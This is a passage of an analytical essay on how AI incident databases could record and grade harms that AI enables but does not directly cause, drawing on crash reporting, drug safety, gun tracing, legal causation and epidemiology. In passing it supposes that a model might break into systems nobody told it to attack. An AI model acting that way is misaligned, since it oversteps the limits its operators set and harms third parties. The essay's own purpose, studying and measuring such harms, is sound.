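The NTSB can list contributing factors only because its investigators spend months on a case and have access to the people and machines involved. Wei and Heim attribute much of the cooperation it receives to its lack of regulatory power, its insulation from politics and its practice of letting outside experts take part. An incident database editor working from three newspaper articles would often have to guess at contributing factors. The board also hands over the lead to the FBI when the attorney general concludes that an accident may have been an intentional crime, so its methods have developed mainly around accidents, whereas enabling harms usually involve a crime.

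### A trigger that does not depend on blame

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, whether or not the system caused them. Its 30-second rule covers crashes in which the system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The system counts as in use even if the driver tried to switch it on and the car prevented it. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking allegedly made another vehicle hit someone. Companies must report even claims they have not verified, within five days for the most serious crashes.

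This leaves companies little room to argue that their product was not to blame. The agency studies the reports for patterns that may reflect a safety defect. To find the few crashes that the system caused, it collects reports of many others.

The rule works best when the company can tell both that its system was in use and that harm occurred. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that makers of driver-assistance systems may never learn of a crash if the car sends them no data and the owner doesn't contact them. A company with better data may therefore appear to have more crashes. The agency also does not adjust the counts for miles driven, because companies do not have to report mileage.

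This problem is worse for AI providers. A car can record both the use of its automated system and the crash, but after a voice-cloning fraud, the provider, the victim and the bank each know only part of what happened. Unless someone combines what they know, no one could tell that a reporting trigger based on use had been met.

### Injuries "associated with" a product

The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) records an injury if it is associated with a consumer product, even if the product did not cause it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has used NEISS since 1972 to estimate how many people go to hospital with injuries associated with each kind of product. Trained coders at a sample of hospitals read every emergency patient's record and pick out the injuries that involved a consumer product.

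CPSC's *NEISS Coding Manual* (2020) describes the injuries it covers as "associated with (not necessarily caused by)" a product. Coders should include carpal tunnel syndrome that developed after someone spent a week hammering a deck together, and an asthma attack that began during a basketball game, even if the hammer or ball wasn't faulty. They can list up to three products for one injury, so they don't have to decide which mattered most.

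The hospitals form a probability sample, meaning that each was chosen at random with a known chance of selection. One recorded case can therefore represent up to 50 similar cases across the country. The National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* estimates that 3,101,789 injuries were associated with stairs, ramps, landings and floors in 2024. This estimate shows where people get hurt, but other research has to establish why, including whether a defect was involved.

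NEISS avoids several of the obstacles that keep harms out of AI databases. A coder checks every patient's file, so an injured person doesn't have to suspect the product, complain about it or interest a journalist. But the product has to appear in the file. A doctor will usually ask how a patient fell, and the patient will mention the stairs, whereas a fraud victim describing a telephone call would seldom mention software.

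The system also leaves out most deliberate harm. Under the 2020 manual, coders exclude assaults and suicide attempts unless everyone involved is aged 12 or under, or the case qualifies for a special study, such as the one covering all injuries involving firearms. Coders therefore normally leave out a stabbing with a kitchen knife but record a shooting, although both weapons worked as designed.

A larger version of NEISS once recorded intentional injuries of every kind. CPSC started it in 2000 with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and 66 of the 96 NEISS hospitals were taking part in 2020. The program ended in 2025 amid job and budget cuts at the CDC, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026). NEISS itself is also changing. CPSC (2026) says the old system had come to rely on roughly 70 of the country's more than 5,000 emergency departments, with none in 14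 states. The agency expects to be collecting electronic records from hospitals in all 50 states by early 2027.

### Medicines and their abuse

Drug-safety systems accept a report as soon as someone suspects that a medicine caused a reaction. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which supports the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme, assesses these reports after they arrive. UMC's *Clinical assessment* explains that it typically takes more than one case to identify a safety signal, a possible link between a drug and a harm that deserves attention. A doctor does not need to prove that the medicine harmed a particular patient, because similar reports from elsewhere may strengthen or weaken the suspicion.

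Drug safety systems have never required a malfunction to record a harm, because a drug can act exactly as its chemistry predicts and still cause an adverse reaction. Since 2012, EU law has also counted the harmful effects of misuse and abuse as adverse reactions. Under this definition, a patient who takes too many painkillers to get high and stops breathing has suffered an adverse reaction. The rule for medical devices would probably treat similar conduct as abnormal use.

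In the United States, the RADARS monitoring programme tracks prescription drug abuse through calls to poison centres, surveys of people entering treatment, and police investigators who specialise in diverted medicines. Its researchers compare the number of cases with both the whole population and the number of people who filled a prescription. Suppose two painkillers each appear in 100 abuse cases, but one has a million patients and the other has 50,000. The second has 20 times as many cases per patient, a difference the raw counts don't show.

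An incident database could collect reports of suspected AI-enabled fraud the way drug regulators collect reports of suspected reactions. Turning those reports into a rate would be much harder, because there are no prescriptions to count for chatbots or voice generators. A company may know how many accounts it has and how much each one uses its product, but outsiders usually don't, and nobody has a complete count of people running a model they downloaded.

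### Tracing guns

Gun tracing is one of the closest parallels to recording an enabling harm, because a gun used in a robbery has usually worked as its maker intended. When police recover a gun, they can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to trace it. *Understanding Crime Gun Tracing to Prevent Gun Violence* (2025), by the gun control advocacy group Everytown, describes how investigators start from the serial number and follow the lawful chain of custody from the manufacturer through the dealers to the first retail buyer.

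According to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*, police can trace a gun if they are conducting a genuine criminal investigation and suspect that someone used the gun in a crime. No one has to decide whether the crime would have happened without the gun. A trace also does not assign blame. The NSSF (2024), the firearm industry's trade association, quotes a 1998 ATF statement that a link to crime guns does not suggest that the dealer or first buyer did anything criminal. Theft is one reason for this caution, since private citizens reported more than a million guns stolen between 2017 and 2021.

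But gun traces are a poor basis for crime statistics. The ATF warns that police do not trace every gun used in crime, that not every traced gun was used in a crime, and that traced guns are not a random sample. Since 2003, Congress has barred the agency from releasing trace data to anyone except law enforcement, so outsiders see little beyond summary figures.

AI databases could copy the practice of identifying a tool without blaming its maker. A record could name the voice generator used in a fraud without implying that its provider was negligent, and providers might cooperate more readily if they believed this. But AI databases cannot copy the use of serial numbers, because a voice on the telephone has no marking that a victim can read, and someone who downloads an open model may leave no sales record.

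### How doctors grade a single case

After a drug report arrives, an assessor has to judge how likely it is that the drug caused the harm. The widely used WHO-UMC system has six categories for this. Four express degrees of likelihood, and the other two are for cases that the assessor cannot judge yet or will never be able to judge.

| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and the patient responded plausibly when the drug was stopped. The event is a recognised effect or a specific, objective disorder. If necessary, giving the drug again confirmed the link. |
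| Probable or likely | The timing is reasonable, another explanation is unlikely, and the response to stopping the drug makes clinical sense. Nobody needs to give the drug again. |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. Information about stopping the drug may be missing or unclear. |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a connection improbable, and other explanations are plausible. |
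| Conditional or unclassified | The assessor needs more data or is still examining it. |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or check it. |

Suppose a woman develops a rash two days after starting an antibiotic. She has no other illness that would explain it, and it fades when she stops taking the drug. Her case would likely be classed as "probable". It could become "certain" if the rash is a recognised effect of that antibiotic and returns when she takes it again. If she had also started a new painkiller the same day, it might be only "possible". If the rash had appeared before the first dose, the drug would be an unlikely cause.

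The last two categories are useful because they distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that the drug did not cause the harm. A report of a rash with no dates is "unassessable". Calling it "unlikely" would suggest that someone had investigated and found a better explanation.

Experts often disagree about such judgements. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, Naranjo and colleagues (1981) had two physicians and four pharmacists independently judge how likely it was that a drug had caused each of 63 suspected reactions, using conventional categories such as "probable" and "possible". Pairs of assessors agreed on only 38% to 63% of cases. Their kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement, were between 0.21 and 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the same people later scored the cases using a fixed list of weighted questions, agreement rose to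 between 83% and 92%. A grading scheme for AI incidents would probably need a similar checklist, since labels alone leave too much to each assessor's judgement.

Doctors can stop a drug and watch the patient to help judge whether it caused a harm. Only some AI cases allow a similar test. A parent can take a chatbot away from a dependent teenager and watch for changes, but nobody can rerun a completed fraud to see whether it would have worked without the cloned voice.

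UMC assesses a series of similar cases using the criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965. They include whether the harm follows the exposure, whether it becomes more common at higher doses, and whether different studies find the same association. These criteria rely on a pattern across many people, so they can support a conclusion that no individual case could.

### The share of harm in a population

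Epidemiologists can estimate how many cases a factor caused without knowing which ones. They start with the relative risk, RR, which is the risk of harm among people exposed to the factor divided by the risk among people who are not. The fraction of cases among exposed people that are due to the exposure is

attributable fraction among the exposed = (RR − 1)/RR

If p is the share of the population that is exposed, the fraction of all cases that are due to the exposure is

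attributable fraction in the population = p(RR − 1)/(1 + p(RR − 1))

Suppose that 20% of a million people take a painkiller that can cause stomach bleeding.

| Group | People | Cases of bleeding in a year | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the painkiller | 200,000 | 600 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Do not take it | 800,000 | 800 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 1,400 | 1.4 in 1,000 |

The relative risk is 3, so the attributable fraction among people who take the painkiller is (3 − 1)/3, or two-thirds. Of the 600 cases of bleeding in this group, 200 would have happened without the drug, and the other 400 are attributable to it. In the whole population, the attributable fraction is (0.2 × 2)/(1 + 0.2 × 2), or about 29%, which is the same 400 cases out of 1,400.

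Both formulas are valid only if the painkiller causes the difference in bleeding between the groups. If people who take it are older or drink more, some of the extra bleeding has other causes, and researchers have to adjust for those causes before calculating the fraction.

For AI, a more basic difficulty is finding out who is exposed. Suppose half the people who take the painkiller hide it. Researchers would then find 300 cases among 100,000 known users and 1,100 among the 900,000 people who appear not to take it. The relative risk would fall to about 2.5 and the population fraction to about 13%. The drug would still cause 400 cases, but the researchers would attribute only about 178 to it. Students who hide their use of chatbots could distort a study of writing skills in the same way.

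Doses and products are also much more stable in medicine than in AI. A 200-milligram tablet will contain the same drug next year, while a chatbot may change within months under the same name. An hour spent correcting grammar with a chatbot is also a different exposure from an hour spent discussing suicide. The share of people exposed can change quickly too. If the proportion taking the painkiller rose from 20% to 50%, the population fraction would rise from 29% to 50%, even though the drug was no more dangerous to each person.

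Enabling harms complicate this further because the person who uses the AI is not the person it harms. In the earlier telephone gang example, $1 calls quadrupled the number of victims without making any single call more likely to succeed. A researcher who compared calls made with and without the generator would therefore find a relative risk of 1 and an attributable fraction of zero. Comparing the population before and after the gang started using the generator would give a relative risk of 4. The second comparison is the right one if nothing else changed.

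### Getting people to report

Even with a well-chosen definition, an incident database depends on people sending in reports. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems are designed both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer information. They suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems.

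The best-known voluntary system is aviation's. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines and removes the names. The aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish the people who filed them. The system has received over two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator copied it and had NASA run the railway version, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more enthusiastic, because these companies compete fiercely and already share little about their models. Aviation's other voluntary schemes also rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

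Pesticide incident reporting may be a better model for enabling harms, because the damage can appear far from the person who used the product. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison centres and several government agencies contribute information. For an AI-enabled fraud, the equivalent contributors would include banks, telephone companies, police and the provider of the voice generator. It would also help to collect complaints where people already make them. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, while 10% told a government agency.

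Publishing the reports is riskier when the harm is deliberate. Explaining how a robot failed helps engineers prevent the same accident, but a detailed account of a criminal's use of a chatbot may help other criminals. Wei and Heim note this danger for security flaws and suggest it may also apply to AI misuse. A database could reduce the risk by publishing the type of harm and the product involved but sharing the method only with investigators.

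A law can also require reports whether or not anything malfunctioned. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government, as Wei and Heim describe. Such a rule could cover a deepfake from a generator that worked as intended, but its coverage depends on what the government makes illegal. A friendly message that a fraudster generates might contain nothing illegal in itself.

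Exemptions in a reporting law need to be drafted as carefully as definitions. Some American states did not require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Research cited by Wei and Heim found that states that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An AI reporting law that exempted systems working as intended would create a similar loophole for enabling harms.

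## Criteria for attributing indirect harm to AI

Drug-safety assessors use agreed categories to rate how likely it is that a medicine harmed a patient. AI incident editors have no similar categories for harms that depend on another person's decision. Courts have dealt with such harms for much longer and have developed several tests of causation.

Suppose again that a retired man sends $9,000 to a fraudster after hearing his grandson's cloned voice. Investigators have confirmed that the voice was cloned, and the voice generator worked as its maker intended. Whether the generator caused his loss depends on which legal test is applied.

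### But-for causation

Under the but-for test, the generator caused the loss if, without it, the man would have kept his money. Most courts start with this test because it identifies whether an action made a difference, as the legal philosopher Michael Moore explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*.

Two of the problems Moore describes apply to the fraud. The first is proof. If someone destroys a ship's life preserver and a sailor then falls overboard and drowns, nobody can be sure that a shipmate would have thrown it in time. Similarly, nobody can be sure that the man would have seen through a human mimic. The second is vagueness, because the test removes the generator without specifying what replaces it. The fraudster might have hired a mimic, sent a text in the grandson's name or chosen another victim, and the test's result depends on which alternative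 an investigator imagines.

Describing the harm in more detail makes the test easier to pass. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, recommends considering whether the harm would have occurred exactly where, when and how it did. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the EU's draft guidance take a similar approach, under which the fraud passes the test. But Moore warns that with enough detail, everything becomes a cause of everything else. If a neighbour's visit delayed the call by ten minutes, the visit was necessary for the fraud to happen exactly when it did. AIID avoids this absurdity only by asking whether the harm would have occurred in "substantially" the same way, which leaves each editor to decide which details matter.

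Another refinement explains why the EU draft still excludes the fraud. Moore gives the example of a speeding train that reaches a spot just as a tree falls there. The train would have avoided the tree at almost any other speed, legal or illegal, so breaking the speed limit was not itself necessary for the accident. Courts that reason this way consider only the wrongful aspect of an action. The EU draft likewise considers only an AI system's malfunction, and the generator had none. This approach is fair for judging a careless driver, but it excludes enabling harm before anyone has examined the evidence.

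### Necessary elements and substantial factors

If two hunters shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither hunter passes the but-for test, yet hardly anyone would say that neither caused the death. Tony Honoré, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, favoured the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, which handles such cases better. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm, and the others in the set would not have been enough without it.

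The fraud seems to pass this test. The set includes the generator, a recording of the grandson, the man's phone number, a believable story and a caller willing to tell it. Without the generator, the other conditions would not have produced a call in the grandson's voice. A mimic could have completed a different set, but that does not rule out the generator as a cause, just as the second hunter does not rule out the first.

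It is hard to show that the conditions were sufficient. According to Honoré, critics of NESS object that reliable rules about what causes what hardly exist outside simple physical processes, such as a bullet through the heart causing death. A familiar voice and a story about jail do not always make a grandfather pay. He may have had several reasons for paying, and the story might have been enough without the voice. NESS also counts the telephone network and the bank as causes. It is more useful for showing that AI contributed to a harm than for showing how much.

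A third test is whether something was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This works well when several fires or pollutants merge, because their contributions can differ in size. AIID's requirement that a system play an important part in the chain of events is one such test. Moore complains that the test is circular and vague. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, included it in 1939 and 1965 but dropped it in 2010. The highest court in Massachusetts has since returned to but-for causation for most cases, including those with several alleged causes, according to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2021).

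People who use this test can also confuse how much of the work an AI did with how much difference it made. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude did most of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign. But if the hackers could have hired equally good staff at the same price, removing Claude would not have spared any of the victims. By contrast, a cloned voice may take up ten seconds of a long fraud and be the only reason it succeeds.

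### Foreseeability and the criminal's free choice

Courts also limit how far responsibility extends along a chain of causes. In Honoré's example, a doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child born as a result grows up to commit a murder. The doctor's mistake was necessary for the murder, but nobody would hold the doctor responsible.

One such limit applies when another person freely chooses to do the harm. Moore lists seven conditions for this choice to break the causal chain, and the fraudster meets all of them. The fraudster acts after the company has released the generator, contributes significantly to the loss, has an independent motive, intends the harm, controls their own movements, is under no duress and is a responsible adult. By this rule, the company did not legally cause the man's loss. A doctor who trusts a misread scan does not break the chain, because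 the doctor intends no harm and is at worst careless. This may help explain why the EU draft's examples of indirect harm include no criminals.

The causal chain can remain intact despite a later person's act if that act was foreseeable. *§ 14.03 Proximate Cause (or "Legal Cause")*, a chapter section on criminal law, reports that many courts treat the reasonable foreseeability of the later act as the "linchpin", although it calls this a slight overstatement. A company that sells voice generators can easily foresee impersonation. But Honoré points out that foreseeability is not a causal test. It affects whether the company deserves blame but doesn't change the man's $9,000 loss.

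Honoré distinguishes between using causes to explain an event and using them to assign responsibility for it. He defends the rule about free choices partly because, without it, nobody could call a success their own. A student's exam result would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible. This is a good reason not to hold a software company responsible for every fraud, but it doesn't justify omitting the software from a record meant to help prevent the next one.

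### Marginal risk

None of these tests measures how much AI added to what fraudsters could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues deal with this question in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which concerns general-purpose models that anyone can download. They measure marginal risk against existing technology, closed models or another suitable baseline, in six steps:

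1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the risk already exists without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For voice cloning, the second step would cover how often fraudsters impersonated relatives before the technology existed. The third would include banks' checks on unusual payments. The fifth might include family passwords, which would work equally well however accurate the clone was.

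Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to assess seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, but stress that the studies were not necessarily wrong.

The researchers' preliminary analyses found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images but a low one for automated searches for software flaws. People had long made fake sexual images with Photoshop, and one earlier Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000. But open models could be adapted to depict a specific person, and once someone had shared an adapted model, people without technical skills could use it easily. Attackers already had tools for finding software flaws, and the researchers knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used open models for this maliciously.

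The second conclusion has become less convincing. By November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was warning that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models. An estimate of marginal risk should therefore include its date, because both AI and the alternatives to it change.

The framework is also used to assess a type of misuse rather than a single case. It could show that voice cloning makes fraud more common without showing that this man would otherwise have kept his money.

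### Six things a record should state

The following criteria are a new proposal, not an existing standard. They combine parts of the legal tests with marginal risk and with ideas from drug safety and gun tracing. A record of an indirect harm should state:

1. what evidence shows that someone used AI;
2. which step the AI system performed;
3. what the next-best tool was, and how AI changed the likelihood, scale, speed or cost of the harm;
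4. whether the provider could have foreseen the use;
5. whether the evidence links AI to this case or only to a group of cases;
6. how confident the assessor is, and why.

Some official forms already partly account for indirect harm. The OECD's reporting template distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor and has a category for intentional misuse, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The European Commission's template includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", but nothing went wrong with the system in the cloned-voice fraud.

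The best evidence that someone used AI usually comes from logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators of incidents involving AI agents have access to activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. Public databases rarely have any of these. A record should therefore show whether the claim of AI use is based on logs, traces on a victim's network, expert analysis of a recording or only a victim's suspicion. Even a provider's logs may be incomplete. Anthropic could see only how the hackers used Claude, so it could not tell whether they also used other models.

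Naming the step AI performed keeps a record from overstating AI's role. In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the break-ins, the use of stolen login details and the final selection of data to take. Claude did most of the work between those decisions. Naming the step can also help identify who could prevent a repeat. If a fraudster used AI to copy a voice, the voice generator's maker could require proof of the speaker's consent, but that precaution would be useless if AI only helped to find phone numbers.

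Assessors will often find it hardest to establish what the attackers would have used instead of AI, so they must be able to answer "unknown". Good evidence would include what the same attackers did before they had AI and how often similar frauds succeed without it. Assessors should judge the four possible changes separately, because they may be able to tell from logs that AI made an attack faster but not that it made success more likely.

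This criterion resembles the "adequate cause" theory, which German civil courts long followed. It requires a cause to raise the probability of the harm significantly. Honoré gives the example of someone who wrongly blocks a path, forcing a walker onto a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, blocking the path was an adequate cause. But if someone delays a traveller, who then catches a later plane that crashes, the delay was not an adequate cause, because it did not make a crash noticeably more likely. A voice generator is like the blocked path if it fools more people than the alternatives would, and more like the delay if it is no better or cheaper than they are.

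An incident record should note whether the harm was foreseeable, but this should not affect the causal grade, because foreseeability does not show whether AI contributed to the harm. Evidence of foreseeability could include earlier incidents or the provider's own rules against the use in question. A regulator would want this information when deciding what to require of providers.

The fifth criterion comes from the legal distinction between general causation, which is whether a chemical can cause a disease at all, and specific causation, which is whether it caused one patient's illness. Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* explains that a claimant in a toxic-substance case still has to prove factual causation, even though this is often difficult. An incident database can accept weaker evidence than a court, but it should not present evidence about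 a group as evidence about one case.

Each attribution needs two confidence ratings, one for whether someone used AI and one for whether the AI made a difference. For the espionage campaign, the first would be high and the second much lower. Paeth and colleagues describe a useful precedent, the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme, in which annotators record the supporting passages and their reasons for each label so that later reviewers can upgrade or downgrade it.

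### Five grades

An assessor could use the six answers to assign one of five grades:

| Grade | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Direct | The system's output or action caused harm with no further person's decision in between. |
| Through a relied-on output | Someone acted on a wrong output, and harm followed. |
| Enabling, shown in the case | A third party used a working system for an identifiable step in this harm, and it made the act possible, cheaper, faster or larger. |
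| Enabling or diffuse, shown only in aggregate | AI increased this kind of harm across a group, but nobody can tell which cases it caused. |
| Unassessable | The evidence is too weak or contradictory to support any other grade. |

The grades describe how AI contributed, not how serious the harm was. "Enabling, shown in the case" does not require proof that the victim would otherwise have escaped, because that would exclude almost every fraud. The disadvantage is that these records include cases in which AI demonstrably helped but the victim would have suffered the same loss without it, so their total is not the number of harms that AI caused.

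Databases should record whether anyone could still supply the evidence missing from an "unassessable" case, as drug-safety assessments do. If the evidence shows that AI played no part, the case is not an AI incident and needs no grade.

A user's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot still doesn't fit neatly into any grade. "Direct" is the closest, because no third person intervened. The confidence rating would have to reflect any doubt about how much the conversations contributed.

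### Four cases

| Case | Evidence that someone used AI | What AI changed | Grade | Confidence that AI made a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor misses a tumour after an AI system wrongly clears a scan | Hospital records | The likelihood of a missed diagnosis | Through a relied-on output | Depends on how often doctors miss such tumours without AI |
| The 2025 espionage campaign | The provider's logs | Speed, labour cost and probably scale | Enabling, shown in the case | High for speed, low for whether the victims would have escaped |
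| A possible leak of Japanese police employees' data in October 2026 | General concern about a wave of attacks | Unknown | Unassessable | No basis for a rating |
| Covert persuasion by a chatbot | The developer's instructions and chat logs | Average opinion, by a small amount | Enabling or diffuse, shown only in aggregate | Low |

The misread scan comes from the EU draft. Its grade is straightforward if the records show that the doctor saw the wrong result and acted on it, but the next-best tool still matters. Suppose that doctors working without AI miss 20% of tumours like this one, while doctors who have seen a false all-clear miss 60%. Out of every 60 tumours missed after a false all-clear, doctors would have missed 20 anyway. Assuming that a false all-clear never helps a doctor find a tumour, the chance that the AI's error made the difference is

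(60 − 20)/60 = 67%

If doctors without AI miss 40%, the chance falls to 33%. The grade is the same in both situations, but the confidence rating should be lower in the second. If the doctor's notes showed that the doctor made the wrong diagnosis before opening the AI's result, the doctor would not have relied on it and the grade would no longer apply. If the system had automatically set a dangerous radiation dose that nobody checked, the harm would be direct.

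The logs from the espionage campaign record Claude carrying out identifiable steps. In one example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours, while a human operator needed only five to 20 minutes to review its findings and approve what to take. This is enough to show that AI saved labour. The most useful further evidence would be the group's record before it used Claude. AI's effect on the scale of the campaign would look small if the group had regularly attacked 30 organisations at once, and large if it had usually managed three. The grade would change to "direct" only if the model had broken into systems that nobody had told it to attack.

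Hackers may have exposed the personal data of tens of thousands of police employees in Japan. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reported this alongside concerns that attackers across the country might be using Chinese-developed AI. In other coverage of the same wave of attacks, *Double Trouble* says that AI tools powered many of them, whereas Xinhua names breached companies, including the operator of the Muji shops, without mentioning AI. An editor's view of AI's role could therefore depend on which article they received first.

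None of this coverage establishes how the attackers reached the police data. Traces of AI hacking software on the police network could change the grade to "enabling, shown in the case". Evidence that someone had simply typed in a stolen password would suggest that the breach did not belong in an AI database. The wave could have its own record, graded "shown only in aggregate", because Japanese officials inferred the use of AI from the general pattern of attacks. That grade should not apply to individual breaches.

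Covert persuasion is different because better records would not solve the attribution problem. If a company secretly told a public chatbot to argue for a policy, a leaked instruction could prove the attempt and chat logs could identify everyone who had encountered the argument, but neither would show whose mind it had changed. A larger experiment than the one by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla could raise confidence in the effect or show that it was too small to matter, but a group-level finding could not establish that any particular person had been persuaded.

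### Everything is enabled by something

Critics can object that once a database includes enabling harms, there is no natural limit on which causes count. Moore notes that England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably required oxygen in the air, timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity. A modern fraud likewise requires electricity, telephones and banks.

The second and third criteria exclude many trivial uses of AI. If a fraudster's email program corrected one spelling mistake, the AI performed a step but made almost no difference to the outcome. The criteria do not exclude telephones, which make a large difference to telephone fraud, but attributing harm to AI does not imply that AI was the only cause. An AI database leaves out telephones because it covers only harms involving AI, just as a gun-tracing system covers guns and not getaway cars.

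The objection will become more serious as AI spreads. If nearly every criminal uses an AI assistant for nearly everything, evidence that a criminal used AI will be about as informative as evidence that they owned a phone. Assessors would then have to rely almost entirely on comparing AI with the next-best tool, for which the evidence is usually weakest. Eventually, there may be no recent crimes committed without AI to use for comparison.

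### False attribution

A wider definition also makes it easier for breached companies and fraud victims to blame AI wrongly. The criteria reduce this risk by requiring assessors to state their evidence and by making it acceptable to say they don't know. They would stop an editor from recording the Japanese police case as an AI-enabled attack just because other attacks that month probably were.

Two assessors could give the same record different grades, as they could with the drug-safety categories. Before adopting the grades, a database should have several people grade the same records independently and publish how often they agree. If agreement were poor, the database might have to combine some grades or add a checklist like the one for drug reactions. Users could also defeat the purpose of the grades by adding up the records in all of them and reporting the total as "harms caused by AI".

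### Overload, liability and the case for narrow definitions

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* defends its focus on serious incidents as a filter, without which authorities could receive a flow of information that requires no action from them. Sidhu and colleagues agree that broader mandatory reporting could burden both companies and authorities, especially if people have to review each report.

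If each complaint took one hour to grade, the 22,364 complaints mentioning AI that the FBI received in 2025 would take about 13 people a full year, and many cases would need much longer. An authority could instead grade a random sample. With 400 complaints, it could estimate the share in each grade to within about five percentage points. Sampling would not help it respond to urgent cases, but it would preserve some information about harms that a severity filter discards because, as Sidhu and colleagues put it, they seem insignificant in isolation and become severe in aggregate.

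There are other good reasons to keep legal definitions narrow. A company that has 15 days to report needs a rule it can apply quickly. It can check a suspected malfunction against its own technical documentation, but it cannot easily find out what a criminal would have done without its product. It can also repair a malfunction, while someone else may be better placed to prevent a fraud. Some legal economists would hold responsible whoever can avoid a loss at the lowest cost, which for a cloned-voice fraud might be the bank.

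These arguments justify a narrow duty to send urgent reports. They are much weaker as a reason to keep public databases narrow, because those databases impose no penalties or deadlines on companies. They are also weaker when the provider has evidence that nobody else can see. Outsiders might have detected the 2025 espionage campaign, but they could hardly have worked out how much of it Claude carried out. A law could require immediate reports of malfunctions and the gravest misuse, and periodic summaries of other confirmed misuse. The EU draft already allows a provider to submit an incomplete first report and investigate afterwards, so a provider does not need to answer all six questions by the first deadline.

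Fear of liability is harder to overcome, because the Commission wants to use the same reports for early warning and for holding providers accountable. Recording an enabling harm does not imply that the provider legally caused it, since the criminal's free choice may break the chain of causation. However, a claimant's lawyer could use a provider's written admission that it had foreseen the crime. Regulators might have to keep the answer to the fourth question confidential, or ask an independent assessor to supply it. Neither precaution would remove the risk entirely, so the criteria would probably work better for outside investigators than for companies reporting on themselves.

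### Benefits left out

The criteria remain open to the objection that they count only harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their framework, which provides no way to weigh the risks of releasing a model against its benefits or the downsides of withholding it. Since prevented attacks leave no incident to grade, even a perfectly graded database could not show whether AI does more harm than good in cybersecurity, or whether withdrawing a particular product would make people safer.

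## Measuring harms that case records cannot hold

Grading recorded cases more accurately does not show how many cases went unrecorded. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is without finding every patient. Mengesha and colleagues borrowed methods from epidemiology to build a procedure for judging whether an AI harm is growing. They tried it on several harms, including chatbots' poor responses to people who talk about suicide.

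### A question in four parts

The procedure starts with a question in a fixed form: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many risk events happen in this timeframe? The four parts give the format its name, SORT. "Are chatbots getting more dangerous?" has no numerical answer, because it names neither the people nor the danger. The version that Mengesha and colleagues used does:

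| Part | Chatbots and self-harm |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it |
| Timeframe | A calendar year, with 2024 compared to 2025 |

The analyst then makes separate estimates of the harm (the number of risk events) and the exposure (the number of opportunities) in each period. The evidence for each estimate belongs to one of four tiers:

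1. a direct count from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports;
2. an estimate that combines several partial sources;
3. a range supplied by experts;
4. abstention.

Analysts should abstain from giving an estimate if the experts cannot agree or if the top of their plausible range is more than a hundred times the bottom. One expert quoted in Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* put the extra casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the Russia-Ukraine war at between 1,000 and 100,000, which is right at that limit. Incident databases are still useful here because the recorded cases set a minimum for the true harm.

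Finally, the analyst compares the two periods and classifies the trend:

| | Harm per exposure is falling | Harm per exposure is rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure is falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence cannot establish both directions, the trend is "unclassifiable". The labels describe direction, not size, so a "mitigating" harm can still be large and growing.

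### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

No public source counts these conversations. Mengesha and colleagues built their estimate mostly from figures about ChatGPT, in four steps:

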